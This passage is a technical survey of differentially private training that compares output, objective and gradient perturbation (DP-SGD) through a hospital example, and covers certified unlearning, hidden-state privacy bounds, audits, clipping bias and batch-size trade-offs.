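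The closest to a direct test is an experiment on certified unlearning by Koloskova and colleagues. They trained a network on all the data, then tried to remove the influence of a random tenth of the records at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One method shrank the final weights to a fixed length and added noise once. Another also shrank the weights, but then took a few dozen training steps on the remaining records, clipping the gradients and adding noise at each step. After either method, they trained the network normally on the remaining records. The table gives the number of passes that a network with 20,000 weights needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

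| Accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Noise once on the final weights | Noise at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Adding noise at each step was better, but only by one or two passes. The gap is so small because unlearning only has to protect the removed records, so Koloskova and colleagues could repair the network afterwards by training on all the others without noise. In the run they plot, the noisy steps cut accuracy almost to zero, and about one pass of ordinary training was then enough to overtake retraining. The hospital has to protect all of its records, so it would have to publish the damaged network or give up more privacy to repair it.

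Their formulas also show that spreading noise over many steps doesn't reduce the total. Without a penalty on large weights, and with the number of steps that minimises the noise per step, each step's noise has a much smaller variance than a single addition would need. Multiplied by the number of steps, however, the variance comes to

36R² ln(1/δ)/ε²

compared with 8R² ln(1.25/δ)/ε² for noise added once. In standard deviations, the noisy steps add about twice as much. Their advantage must come from the gradients, which can correct some of the damage along the way. (The experiments used a more precise formula, so the actual ratio may differ.)

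Other unlearning methods for networks differ in where they add noise, but the comparisons are mostly between formulas. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) adds noise to the weights at the end of training and tabulates how much several methods require. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the noise required by Rewind-to-Delete grows exponentially with the smoothness constant β, roughly as one would expect from the growth recursion.

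In larger networks, unlearning can fail even when noise is added at each step. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that with millions of weights, the noise is larger than the clipped updates in many coordinates, and that further training can't fully restore the lost accuracy. Noisy unlearning starts from weights that the removed records have already shaped, so the noise has to hide a difference that may be as large as 2R, whereas in DP-SGD it only has to hide one clipped gradient at a time.

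## When noise on the final weights works as well or better

Output perturbation, which adds noise to the final weights, fails for neural networks because nobody can prove a useful limit on how far one record moves those weights. Researchers can prove such a limit for convex losses, and in 2017 Wu and colleagues found that noise on the final weights could make a convex model up to four times as accurate as noise on the gradients. Better privacy accounting has since reversed that result. But output perturbation is still easier to implement, and it can protect the last layer of a neural network if the other layers are public.

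### Logistic regression with a penalty

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni (2008), in *Privacy-preserving logistic regression*, applied output perturbation to logistic regression with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². If every patient's measurements form a vector of length at most 1, replacing one of n records changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2/n. The penalty makes the loss curve upward by at least λ, so the lowest point moves by at most

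sensitivity = 2/(nλ)

With 10,000 patients and λ = 0.01, this limit is 0.02. Wu and colleagues' limit for the same penalty is twice as large because it also includes the gradient of the penalty, which is the same in both datasets.

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni then add a noise vector with a random direction and a random length. For a model with d weights, the length averages d × 2/(nλε), or 0.4 for 20 weights at ε = 1. This noise can guarantee privacy with δ = 0, which Gaussian noise can't, but its average length grows in proportion to d rather than √d, as it does for Gaussian noise. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two vectors are about equally long for 28 weights, but for 784 weights the Gaussian vector is a fifth as long.

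*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) extended the proof to other differentiable convex losses. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) showed that the loss need not be differentiable, so output perturbation also works for support vector machines, whose usual loss has a jump in its slope.

### Adding noise once, inside a database

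Wu and colleagues learned from developers at several database companies that none of the major tools for machine learning inside a database offered private training. The private methods of the time were inaccurate and required changes deep in the code. Wu and colleagues therefore left the training code alone and added noise after the last pass.

They built this into Bismarck, a system that runs stochastic gradient descent inside a database, with about ten lines of Python. For comparison, they also implemented two methods that add noise at every step, from Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013) and Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014). Each took dozens of lines of C in the code that updates the weights.

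Output perturbation added almost nothing to the running time. With batches of 10, the other two methods took two to three times as long, and with one record per step up to six times as long, because they drew a new noise vector at every step. With batches of 500, the difference nearly disappeared.

The main accuracy tests used logistic regression on handwritten digits (MNIST), protein data with 72,876 training records and forest map data with 498,010. Wu and colleagues randomly projected the digits from 784 measurements to 50, because more weights require more noise. They trained for five or ten passes over the data in batches of 50, with and without a regularization penalty.

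Output perturbation was the most accurate private method in every test. It was up to four times as accurate as the others when Wu and colleagues chose the training settings on public data, and up to 3.5 times when they chose them privately. On the forest data, it nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training at an epsilon of about 0.05, while Bassily and colleagues' method needed about 0.4. On another dataset of 10.5 million records, output perturbation barely reduced accuracy.

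The factor of four almost certainly comes from the digit data, which has ten classes. A model ruined by noise is right about 10% of the time on ten classes, but it would still be right about half the time on two. On the protein data, Bassily and colleagues' method came very close to output perturbation.

More passes can make output perturbation worse if the loss is convex but has no penalty, because the limit 2kLη/b grows with the number of passes k. On the digits, with epsilon 4 and one record per step, accuracy fell from 71% after one pass to 45% after twenty. With batches of 10, twenty passes gave 71%.

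With a penalty, the limit is the same for any number of passes, so the hospital could keep training until the loss stops falling and then add the noise. With the two rival methods, it would have to choose the number of passes in advance, because that number determines the noise at each step.

### Why the result is out of date

Neither rival method used the moments accountant. Bassily and colleagues used strong composition, which requires about 4.5 times as much noise as the moments accountant in Abadi and colleagues' example. Wu and colleagues mention Abadi and colleagues' work on deep learning but didn't test it.

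The learning rates differed too. Without a penalty, output perturbation used a fixed rate of 1/√m for m records, which is about 0.004 for the digits. The 2013 method used 1/√t at step t, so at the hundredth step its rate was 0.1, about 25 times higher. A higher learning rate also magnifies the noise in each gradient.

The tests with a penalty have a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues divided the sensitivity by the batch size of 50, but the strongly convex limit doesn't fall with the batch size. Those models had only a fiftieth of the noise that the corrected limit requires, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well output perturbation works at the stated epsilon. The tests without a penalty don't have this flaw, and output perturbation also did better in those.

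The 2017 result is sound evidence that output perturbation was better than the gradient methods of 2013 and 2014 on convex models trained for a few passes. With a modern privacy accountant and equal settings, the two approaches would leave about the same noise on the weights if the noise added during training simply accumulated, but in practice that noise often shrinks as training continues.

### Later steps shrink earlier noise

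Yu, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2019, in *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, that DP-SGD has an advantage even when the loss is convex. The reason is easiest to see in a single direction where the loss has curvature κ. If a weight is a distance e from the lowest point, the slope there is κe, and a step with learning rate η reduces the distance to (1 − ηκ)e. It makes no difference whether the weight was off because of its starting value or because of earlier noise. If step t added noise z to the gradient, then by step T what remains of it in the weight has size

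ηz × (1 − ηκ)^(T − t)

For a loss with strong convexity μ, each gradient step with step size η multiplies the noise from earlier steps by at most 1 − ημ. Output perturbation adds its noise after the last step, so no later step shrinks it.

Curvature also helps output perturbation by bringing two training runs closer together. But the hospital can rely only on curvature that every possible dataset would have, which for penalised logistic regression is λ, the curvature of the penalty alone. DP-SGD's privacy proof doesn't use curvature, so its noise can shrink at whatever rate the real patients' data produce.

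Yu and colleagues measured the curvature of linear regression on four datasets. The curvature in the flattest direction ranged from 0.000009 to 0.0067, while the average over all directions ranged from 0.19 to 0.40.

In the earlier example with 60,000 records, DP-SGD's noise settles at about 0.009 in a direction with curvature 0.2, while output perturbation leaves noise of 0.32 in every direction. The average increase in loss is half the curvature times the square of the noise, so output perturbation raises the loss over a thousand times as much in this direction. DP-SGD's noise barely shrinks in a very flat direction, but noise there has little effect on the loss.

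Yu and colleagues turned this into a bound on the expected extra loss. Leaving out constants and the dependence on delta, the bounds for a strongly convex loss are

output perturbation: βp/(μ²n²ε²)

gradient perturbation on all records at each step: βp ln(n)/(ν²n²ε²)

where p is the number of weights, β is the smoothness and ν is what they call the expected curvature. If ν is close to the average curvature, replacing μ with ν improves the bound by a factor of about 3,600 on one of their four datasets. The extra ln(n) is less than 12 even for 100,000 records. But ν is close to the average only if the noise is large compared with the distance from the lowest point, and the noise that builds up in flat directions counts towards that distance. The bound may therefore promise more than some training runs deliver.

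They also compared the methods on real data. Epsilon was 1 for the digits and 0.1 for census records (Adult) and two text collections (Real-sim and RCV1). The table gives accuracy in percent. "Loss" means noise added to the loss function, and "full-batch" means gradient perturbation that uses every record at every step.

| Dataset | Features | No privacy | Final weights | Loss | DP-SGD | Full-batch |
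|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 104 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| MNIST | 784 | 91.9 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| Real-sim | 20,958 | 93.3 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| RCV1 | 47,236 | 93.5 | 66.7 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 74.9 |

Gradient perturbation did best on all four datasets, but DP-SGD's 18-point lead over output perturbation on MNIST is misleading because Yu and colleagues trained ten two-class models for output perturbation and divided the privacy budget among them, while they trained one DP-SGD model for all ten digits. On the other datasets, DP-SGD led by 0.6 to 3.7 points. Yu and colleagues also took the settings for the competing methods from an earlier benchmark but chose the number of steps and the learning rate for their own method.

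DP-SGD had done worse in that earlier benchmark, by Iyengar and colleagues. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's use of a loose formula to set the noise, instead of a numerical calculation of the privacy loss, and to its failure to lower the learning rate during training. On convex problems, the gap between the methods is small enough for details like these to determine which does better.

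### Where output perturbation is more flexible

Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, argue that people have underestimated output perturbation. Their sensitivity limit concerns only the lowest point of the loss, so the hospital can use any optimiser that gets close enough to that point, including accelerated methods that need far fewer steps than plain gradient descent. An earlier proof by other researchers applied only to gradient descent.

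Their analysis also covers objectives that aren't averages over the records. A hospital might want to minimise the loss on its worst-predicted patient, or train a model whose predictions stay accurate when someone deliberately alters the measurements. Standard DP-SGD assumes the gradient is a sum with one term per record, whereas output perturbation needs only a limit on how far the objective's lowest point can move when one record changes.

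If the objective is the loss of the worst-predicted patient, though, a single record can change the whole objective. The general limit then rises from 2L/(nμ) to 2L/μ, so having more patients no longer reduces the noise.

Lowy and Razaviyayn also give guarantees with delta equal to zero. The usual Gaussian version of DP-SGD can't provide these at any noise level, so the hospital can't use it if it has promised its patients such a guarantee.

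Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the noise itself. They draw a random direction and set the noise vector's length to the absolute value of a single draw from a bell curve, instead of drawing a separate value for each weight. They recommend this for models with 14 or more weights when δ = 10⁻⁵. The vector is shorter on average, but a hospital that publishes one model gets only one draw, and the length varies far more from draw to draw. About one draw in sixty is more than three times the average length.

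### Adding noise to the loss function

The paper that introduced private logistic regression also proposed a third method, objective perturbation. Before training, the hospital draws a random vector b and adds b·w/n to the loss, which tilts it slightly in a random direction. It then finds and publishes the weights that minimize the tilted loss.

The privacy proof works backwards from the published weights w. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so for any given dataset exactly one b leads to w. For a neighbouring dataset a different b leads to w, but the two values of b differ by at most 2, because one record's gradient has length at most 1. If the density of b is proportional to e^(−ε‖b‖/2), their densities differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

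The total privacy loss is a little more than this, because the weights depend on b through the curvature of the loss, and one record can change that curvature slightly. The 2008 proof left this out. Chaudhuri and colleagues corrected it by setting aside part of epsilon. For logistic regression, that part is 2 ln(1 + 1/(4nλ)). With 10,000 patients, it is a negligible 0.005 when λ = 0.01, but 0.45 when λ = 0.0001.

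Apart from that correction, the tilt in objective perturbation moves the lowest point by about b/(nκ) in a direction with curvature κ. Output perturbation adds noise distributed like b/(nλ) in every direction. Since κ is never less than λ, objective perturbation adds no more noise in any direction and much less in directions of high curvature. It therefore gets some of the benefit of curvature that Yu and colleagues attribute only to gradient perturbation. In the flattest directions, however, its noise is as large as output perturbation's.

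In simulations with 17,500 artificial records, Chaudhuri and Monteleoni found an error rate of 14% with objective perturbation and 30% with output perturbation, on data that ordinary logistic regression classified almost perfectly. When they flipped some of the labels near the boundary between the classes, the rates were 19% and 33%, compared with 5% for ordinary training. On Yu and colleagues' real datasets, objective perturbation did better than output perturbation in two of the four comparisons and worse in the other two. The version they tested also added some noise to the final weights, because training may stop before reaching the minimum.

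Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, avoid that second helping of noise. They run a fixed number of gradient descent steps on the tilted loss:

w ← w − η × (gradient + z)

The random vector z is the same at every step. They prove that each possible z still leads to different final weights, at least within a region that contains almost all the likely values of z, so the backwards argument works without reaching the exact lowest point. The proof covers logistic regression and similar models with a penalty, and the number of steps it requires grows with the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. At λ = 0.0001 that ratio is about 2,500 for logistic regression, which probably means tens of thousands of steps, each using all the records.

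*Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026) adds a random quadratic term, which curves the loss instead of tilting it, and no longer requires the gradient to be bounded everywhere. But most versions of objective perturbation need a penalty on large weights. If the hospital uses the weights to estimate how strongly smoking is linked to heart disease, for example, the penalty will make the link look weaker than it is. *Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap* (2025) uses simulation to correct this bias.

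### Choosing a method

The hospital can decide by checking four things in order.

1. Is the loss convex in the weights that the hospital will train? If not, it should use DP-SGD.
2. Is there a proved limit on every record's gradient without clipping? For logistic regression, scaling each patient's measurements to length at most 1 provides one. Clipping the gradients instead can invalidate the convex limit.
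3. How many passes does training need? Without a penalty, output perturbation works best with a few passes and large batches. If training needs many passes or an unknown number, the hospital needs a penalty strong enough to keep 2/(nλ) small.
4. Can anyone change the training code? If so, DP-SGD will probably be more accurate even for a convex loss. If the hospital uses a closed program, output perturbation may be the only practical choice, but the hospital must still know enough about the program to be sure that the limit applies.

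### Training only the last layer

A neural network can pass this test if the hospital trains only its last layer. Suppose the hospital downloads a network trained on public images and freezes every layer except the last. For each scan, the frozen layers produce a list of, say, 512 numbers, called features. The hospital scales each list to length 1 and trains a penalised logistic regression on them to predict one disease.

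*Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (2016) uses the same idea in its proof for output perturbation, where the features can include any nonlinear calculation as long as their length is at most 1. The frozen weights don't depend on the hospital's patients, so replacing Jane Smith's scan changes only her own list of features. The many valleys in the full network's loss don't matter, because training never moves the frozen weights. The argument would fail if the "public" network had already learned from the hospital's scans, or if every list were scaled by the longest one in the dataset, because one patient could then change everyone's features.

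Models of this kind can be useful under a strict privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) reports 67.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 1 from privately training a last layer on 4,096 features that a network had learned from synthetic images. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022) cites state-of-the-art private results on ImageNet from training only the last layer. The ImageNet results used DP-SGD, so they don't show how well output perturbation would do on the same features.

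For the hospital, with 10,000 patients and λ = 0.01, Wu and colleagues' limit is 0.04. At epsilon 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the classical Gaussian formula multiplies this limit by 5.3, which gives noise of about 0.21 per weight.

The model scores a patient by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Since the feature vector has length 1, the noise in the score is also about 0.21, whether there are 512 features or 5,000. That is enough to move a patient's predicted risk from 50% to about 55%. The penalty allows scores of up to about 12 in either direction, so the noise doesn't have to hide a clear difference between sick and healthy patients.

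With λ = 0.0001, the noise in the score would be about 21, and the predictions would be nearly useless. The hospital therefore needs public features that let a strongly penalised model, with its small weights, tell the sick from the healthy.

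## Whether publishing only the final weights allows less noise

The standard accounting for DP-SGD assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step. The hospital plans to publish only the final weights, so it seems to be adding extra noise to protect thousands of earlier versions that nobody outside will ever see. With output perturbation, the noise only has to hide a difference between final weights. If a privacy proof accounted for the secrecy of the earlier versions, the hospital might be able to train with less noise at the same epsilon. Researchers call the case where an attacker sees only the final weights the hidden-state setting.

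For convex losses, researchers have proved that publishing only the final weights allows less noise, but these proofs would let the hospital reduce its noise only slightly, if at all, over 5,000 steps. For neural networks, a counterexample from 2024 rules out a reduction that applies to every loss, and the privacy bounds that researchers have proved under extra assumptions are too weak to help the hospital.

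### How much the earlier versions reveal

The simplest case is a linear loss, where a record's gradient doesn't depend on the weights. The final weights are then the starting weights, minus the sum of all the gradient steps, plus the sum of all the noise. If every step uses every record, Jane Smith's record shifts the weights by the same amount each time. Publishing only the final weights doesn't allow less noise in this case, because an attacker who sees only those weights learns as much about her as one who sees every step, just as the average of many equally noisy measurements is as informative as the full list.

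Random batches change this, because an attacker who sees only the total can't pick out the steps in which Jane's record seems to be present. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) cites a result for linear losses by Choquette-Choo and colleagues that makes the possible reduction in noise easy to estimate. In the hospital's plan, Jane's record is in about 50 of the 5,000 batches, and the total noise is 4 × √5,000 ≈ 283 times the clipping limit. With and without her record, the final weights therefore follow bell curves whose centres are about 50/283 = 0.177 standard deviations apart. The Gaussian accountant, which counts the privacy loss from every step, gives 0.180, so hiding the intermediate weights would reduce the required noise by less than 2%.

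The saving is much larger when there is little noise. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, a sampling rate of 0.01 and 1,024 steps, the same two calculations give 0.64 and 2.3. At that noise level a single step can expose Jane, so hiding the individual steps helps a great deal.

### Amplification by iteration

*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proved the first general result of this kind. It covers a smooth convex loss and one pass through the data, with one record per step. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise that each step adds to each weight. As in the growth recursion, replacing Jane's record opens a gap of at most g = 2ηL, which later steps can't widen.

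Their proof hides the gap in instalments. In Rényi differential privacy, hiding a gap g with Gaussian noise s costs an amount proportional to (g/s)². Suppose k steps remain, including the one that uses Jane's record. The proof uses the noise from each step to hide 1/k of the gap, and between steps the part still to be hidden doesn't grow. After k steps nothing is left, and the total cost is

k × (g/(ks))² = g²/(ks²)

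Publishing only the final weights protects a patient as well as a single draw of noise √k times as large would, where k is the number of steps from the one that uses the patient's record to the end of the pass, counting both. In a pass over 10,000 patients, the first patient is as well protected as if the noise were 100 times larger, while the last gets no extra protection. Feldman and colleagues suggest finishing the pass on public records. If there are 99 of them, even the last patient is as well protected as if the noise were ten times larger.

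Unlike the gain from random sampling, this gain doesn't require a random or secret order. But it applies to only a single pass, and the privacy loss still grows over many passes.

### When the privacy loss stops growing

With a strongly convex loss, each step shrinks the effect of earlier ones, so Jane's early contributions fade. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, used this to prove that the privacy loss levels off when every step uses all the records. They also found a loss and a pair of datasets that match their limit. In units of what standard accounting charges for one step, T steps cost at most

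(4/(ηλ)) × (1 − e^(−ηλT/2))

where λ is the strong convexity. With a learning rate of 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the cost never exceeds that of 8,000 steps, however long the hospital trains. For 20,000 steps, the hospital would need about 37% less noise than standard accounting requires. For 5,000 steps the formula gives about 5,700, so standard accounting is still the better choice.

Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, extended the result to small batches. Their limit is certain to improve on standard accounting after 1/(ηλ) + n/b passes, where n is the number of records and b is the batch size. The hospital would need 2,100 passes to reach that point, but it plans only 50.

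Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the need for strong convexity. They assume a smooth convex loss whose gradients have length at most L, and after each step they move the weights back into a fixed region of diameter D if they have left it. If the clipping limit equals L, so that clipping changes nothing, their result for small epsilon is

ε ≤ constant × (q/σ) × √(min(T, T*) × ln(1/δ)), where T* = Dn/(ηL)

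Up to T* steps, the privacy loss grows as usual with the square root of the number of steps. Training beyond T* steps does not increase it further.

The proof analyzes only the last t steps. By the time they begin, the two runs may have drifted apart by at most D. Standard accounting gives a privacy loss proportional to t(ηL/n)²/s² for these steps. Their noise must also hide the earlier drift, which adds a loss of D²/(ts²) by amplification by iteration. A larger t raises the first loss and lowers the second, and the two are equal when t = Dn/(ηL).

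Suppose the hospital trains a logistic regression with L = 1 and keeps the weights in a region of diameter 10. Ignoring constants, the privacy loss then levels off after T* = 2,000,000 steps, or 20,000 passes over the data. For it to level off within 5,000 steps, the diameter could be at most 0.025, so the weights could barely change during training.

A better proof could improve this formula by at most a constant factor. Altschuler and Talwar constructed neighbouring datasets for which one training run wanders at random within an interval of length D while the other drifts towards one end. An attacker can tell the final weights of the two runs apart almost as well as the formula allows. For general convex losses and fewer than T* steps, standard accounting is therefore already about right.

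A penalty on large weights would help more. For strongly convex losses, Altschuler and Talwar's threshold falls to about 1/(ηλ) steps times a logarithmic factor. With λ = 0.01, that is 2,000 steps times the factor, so the hospital might be close to being able to add less noise.

Clipping is also an obstacle because clipped gradients may not come from a convex loss. Ye and Shokri avoid this for logistic regression by limiting the length of each patient's vector of measurements, clipping only the part of the gradient that comes from the data, then adding the gradient of the penalty.

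### A loss that stores every step

Altschuler and Talwar suspected that convexity was essential, because two runs on a non-convex loss can separate at the boundary between two valleys. Annamalai later constructed a non-convex loss for which hiding the earlier weights does not improve privacy.

The model has a single weight. Its low digits hold the latest noisy gradient sum, and its high digits hold a running total of the evidence that a particular record is in the data. Suppose the noise multiplier is 1, the sampling rate is 0.1 and the weight is now 1,230.8. The next step works like this:

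1. The gradient function rounds the weight to the nearest ten, which separates the total, 1,230, from the latest noisy value, 0.8.
2. It calculates how strongly 0.8 suggests that the record was in the last batch, using the same formula for privacy loss that accountants use. The answer is about 0.034.
3. It multiplies this by 1,000 and rounds up to a multiple of ten, which gives 40. The step adds 40 to the total and erases the 0.8.
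4. DP-SGD adds fresh noise to the low digits. If the record is in the new batch, it adds 1 as well.

Clipping would normally prevent a gradient from moving the weight by 40. But Annamalai's dataset contains ten billion identical records, and each one in the batch contributes a share of the move far below the clipping limit. The noise is rarely large enough to change the tens digit, so the final weight still contains the total, which is the sum of the privacy losses from every step, apart from rounding. Someone who had watched the whole run could do no better than an attacker who reads this total from the final weight.

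Annamalai checked this by training 5,000 times with the record and 5,000 times without it, at proved epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The epsilon measured from the final weight matched the proved one in every setting.

No theorem can therefore show that hiding the intermediate weights allows less noise for every loss, and DP-SGD's standard guarantee covers every loss. Ordinary networks may still leak less when only the final weights are published. The gradient in Annamalai's example jumps wherever the rounding changes and depends on the noise multiplier and sampling rate, and the example needs a vast number of records to copy the total from step to step. Annamalai leaves open whether commonly used losses have some property that prevents the weights from storing the total this way.

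### Limits for non-convex losses

Researchers have proved limits on the privacy loss for non-convex loss functions by making other assumptions. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) show in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* that the privacy loss levels off exponentially fast if training clips the gradients, draws random batches and keeps the weights in a bounded region. Their proof does not require the loss function to be convex or smooth.

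The level is low only if one step's noise is comparable to the size of the whole region. In the paper's illustration, each step adds noise of 1 per weight in a region 3 across. At epsilon 3, the formula gives a final delta of about 0.0014, which is already fourteen times 1/n for 10,000 patients. With the hospital's noise of only 0.002 per weight per step and a region 10 across, the formula gives a delta of practically 1, which is no privacy guarantee.

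Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, also keep the weights in a bounded region, but use a different argument. They assume the gradient is smooth or satisfies a weaker continuity condition, which rules out jumps like those in Annamalai's loss. As in Feldman and colleagues' proof, the noise from each step hides part of the gap. Without convexity, however, each step can stretch the remaining gap by a factor of 1 + ηβ, so noise from later steps hides less and less of the original gap.

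With a learning rate of 0.05 and β = 1, an unlimited number of later steps hides only as much as about ten steps would with a convex loss. If every step uses all 10,000 records, the clipping limit is 1 and the region is 10 across, Chien and Li's formula levels off after about 100 billion steps, compared with two million in the convex case. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) also proves a limit for smooth non-convex losses and notes that it grows with the square of the region's diameter, whereas the convex limit grows in proportion to the diameter.

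A real network would probably do worse than this example, because β may be much larger than 1 or may not exist. Chien and Li measured the continuity of a small network to illustrate their method, but don't claim that networks satisfy the condition in general. They suggest analysing each layer separately to get smaller constants.

*Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses* (Kong and Ribero, 2025) studies training that goes through fixed batches in the same order on every pass. This kind of training matters in practice because random sampling is difficult with very large datasets. The paper assumes a known limit on how sharply each record's loss curves upward and downward. One of its results doesn't require the weights to stay within a bounded region, but its bound on privacy loss grows with the number of passes.

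With clipping, this second result is no improvement, because its formula gives a privacy loss at least as large as the sum of the losses from each use of Jane's record. Without clipping, it can reduce the noise needed. For example, if both curvatures are at most 1, no gradient is ever longer than 1, and the hospital makes fifty passes, the formula requires about half as much noise as adding up the losses. But if the hospital draws random batches, standard accounting requires only about a fifth of that reduced amount.

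*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) extends the study of hidden states to training methods that use values of the loss instead of its gradients.

### What audits find

An audit estimates epsilon by training many models with a planted record and many without it, then having an attacker guess which models were trained on the record. If the attacker detects the record in 50% of the runs that used it and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others, then, ignoring delta, epsilon must be at least ln(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3. If the measured epsilon is close to the proved one, the proved bound can't be improved much. If it is much lower, either the proof is loose or the attack is weak.

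Annamalai reviews several years of audits, which generally found less leakage from the final weights than the proofs allow. The table combines that review with Annamalai's own audit.

| What the attacker sees | Training | Measured epsilon compared with the proved one |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Ordinary loss, worst-case datasets | Matches |
| Every step | Ordinary loss, natural datasets | Matches |
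| Final weights | Ordinary loss, random batches | Lower |
| Final weights | Ordinary loss, all records at every step | Close |
| Final weights | Annamalai's loss, random batches | Matches |

Attacks on the final weights have improved. In 2019, Jayaraman and Evans found a large gap between the leakage they measured and the proved limit. A year later, Jagielski and colleagues narrowed it by adding specially designed records to the training data and starting every run from the same weights. Part of the original gap therefore came from weak attacks, which may also explain some of what remains.

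The strongest evidence against using less noise comes from training on all the records at every step. Even with ordinary losses, the final weights can then leak nearly as much as the proof allows for all the steps together. With random batches, keeping the intermediate weights secret may reduce the leak, but a low measurement doesn't prove that it does.

### When other people see the earlier weights

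In federated learning, the server normally sends the current model to the participants in every round, so the earlier versions aren't secret. Feldman and colleagues point out that their analysis rules out sharing these intermediate versions. The standard analysis of DP-SGD covers their release, so the hospital could share every noisy version without raising epsilon.

The hospital would still have to keep the batches secret to count the privacy gain from random sampling when it calculates epsilon. This is hard when the participants are separate organisations, because anyone watching the network can see who sends an update. Feldman and colleagues note that hiding who takes part could require every participant to communicate at every step.

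Output perturbation needs fresh noise on every model that the participants exchange. With Gaussian noise and the same sensitivity each time, each of ten exchanged models needs about √10, or 3.2, times as much noise as a single released model would.

A guarantee for the final weights alone does not cover published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Suppose the hospital releases its network after 2,500 steps and again after 5,000. Standard accounting covers both releases at the epsilon for 5,000 steps. To use a hidden-state limit instead, the hospital would have to treat the first release as a new public starting point, calculate the limit for each half of the training separately, and add the two privacy losses.

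The hospital might also publish an average of the weights from the last few hundred steps, which often predicts better than the last version. Standard accounting covers this average, because computing it is post-processing of weights that are already private, but a limit proved only for the last version does not.

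## What noise during training costs and how it goes wrong

DP-SGD can give the hospital a private network that works, but the network will be less accurate than an ordinary one and take more computing power to train. Clipping and noise both distort the gradients, which makes the network worse at learning patterns, especially those that few patients share. Several common programming mistakes can also make the network much less private than its stated epsilon implies.

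### How clipping changes the answer

Abadi and colleagues warn that if the clipping limit is too low, the average clipped gradient may point in a very different direction from the true one. For example, suppose 90 patients stayed 2 days and 10 stayed 30 days, an average of 4.8 days. Without clipping, a model with a single weight w and the loss (w − x)²/2 for each patient, where x is the length of stay, would settle at 4.8.

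Now clip every gradient at 1. When w is near 2, each long-stay patient pulls it up with a force of 1 instead of 28, while each short-stay patient pulls it down with a force of w − 2. The two groups balance when

90 × (w − 2) = 10 × 1

so the model settles at about 2.1 days. This error has nothing to do with noise, so neither more steps nor more patients in the same proportions would correct it. A clipping limit of 26 would bring the answer back to 4.8, but it would also add 26 times as much noise.

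In practice, people accept a lot of clipping. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues set the clipping limit at 1 and checked that it shortened most gradients, as earlier work recommends. This needn't do much harm, because a higher learning rate would undo the clipping if it shortened all gradients by the same factor.

### How long the noise is

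The network that Abadi and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had about 71,000 weights. With C = 4, σ = 4 and batches of 600, each step adds noise of 4 × 4/600 ≈ 0.027 to each entry of the average gradient. Over all the weights, the noise vector has a length of about

0.027 × √71,000 ≈ 7.1

If C limits each record's whole gradient, the average gradient can't be longer than 4. It is usually much shorter because different records' gradients partly cancel, so most of each step is in a random direction.

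The network can still learn because the noise is spread over 71,000 directions. Along the average gradient, the noise is only about 0.027, so even an average gradient of length 0.5 would be about 19 times as large. The rest of the noise moves the weights perpendicular to the gradient, which matters only as far as the loss is sensitive to those directions.

Abadi and colleagues found that adding hidden units didn't reduce accuracy, even though the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. They suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better. But they did not hold the amount of computation fixed, and a hospital with limited computing power may do better to use it for larger batches than for a larger network.

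### What larger batches buy

Larger batches dilute the noise, but they also include Jane Smith's record more often, so the hospital needs a higher noise multiplier to keep the same epsilon. The table shows both effects for the digit network, with 60,000 records, 10,000 steps and an epsilon of about 1.

| Batch size | Noise multiplier needed | Length of noise per step | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
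| 60 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 600 | 4 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 6,000 | 39 | 7.0 | 1,000 |

These figures use the Gaussian accountant, which understates epsilon when there is little noise, so a batch of 60 needs somewhat more noise than they show. Increasing the batch from 60 to 600 cuts the noise by almost half, but increasing it again to 6,000 takes ten times as much computation and barely reduces the noise further. McKenna and colleagues note that the batch size at which returns start to diminish grows roughly in proportion to N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of steps. For this network, that expression happens to equal 600.

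Larger batches help more if the hospital also takes fewer steps. With batches of 6,000 and 1,000 steps, which is still 100 passes through the data, the noise multiplier can fall to about 12 and the noise per step to a length of 2.2. However, the network then has a tenth as many steps to learn in.

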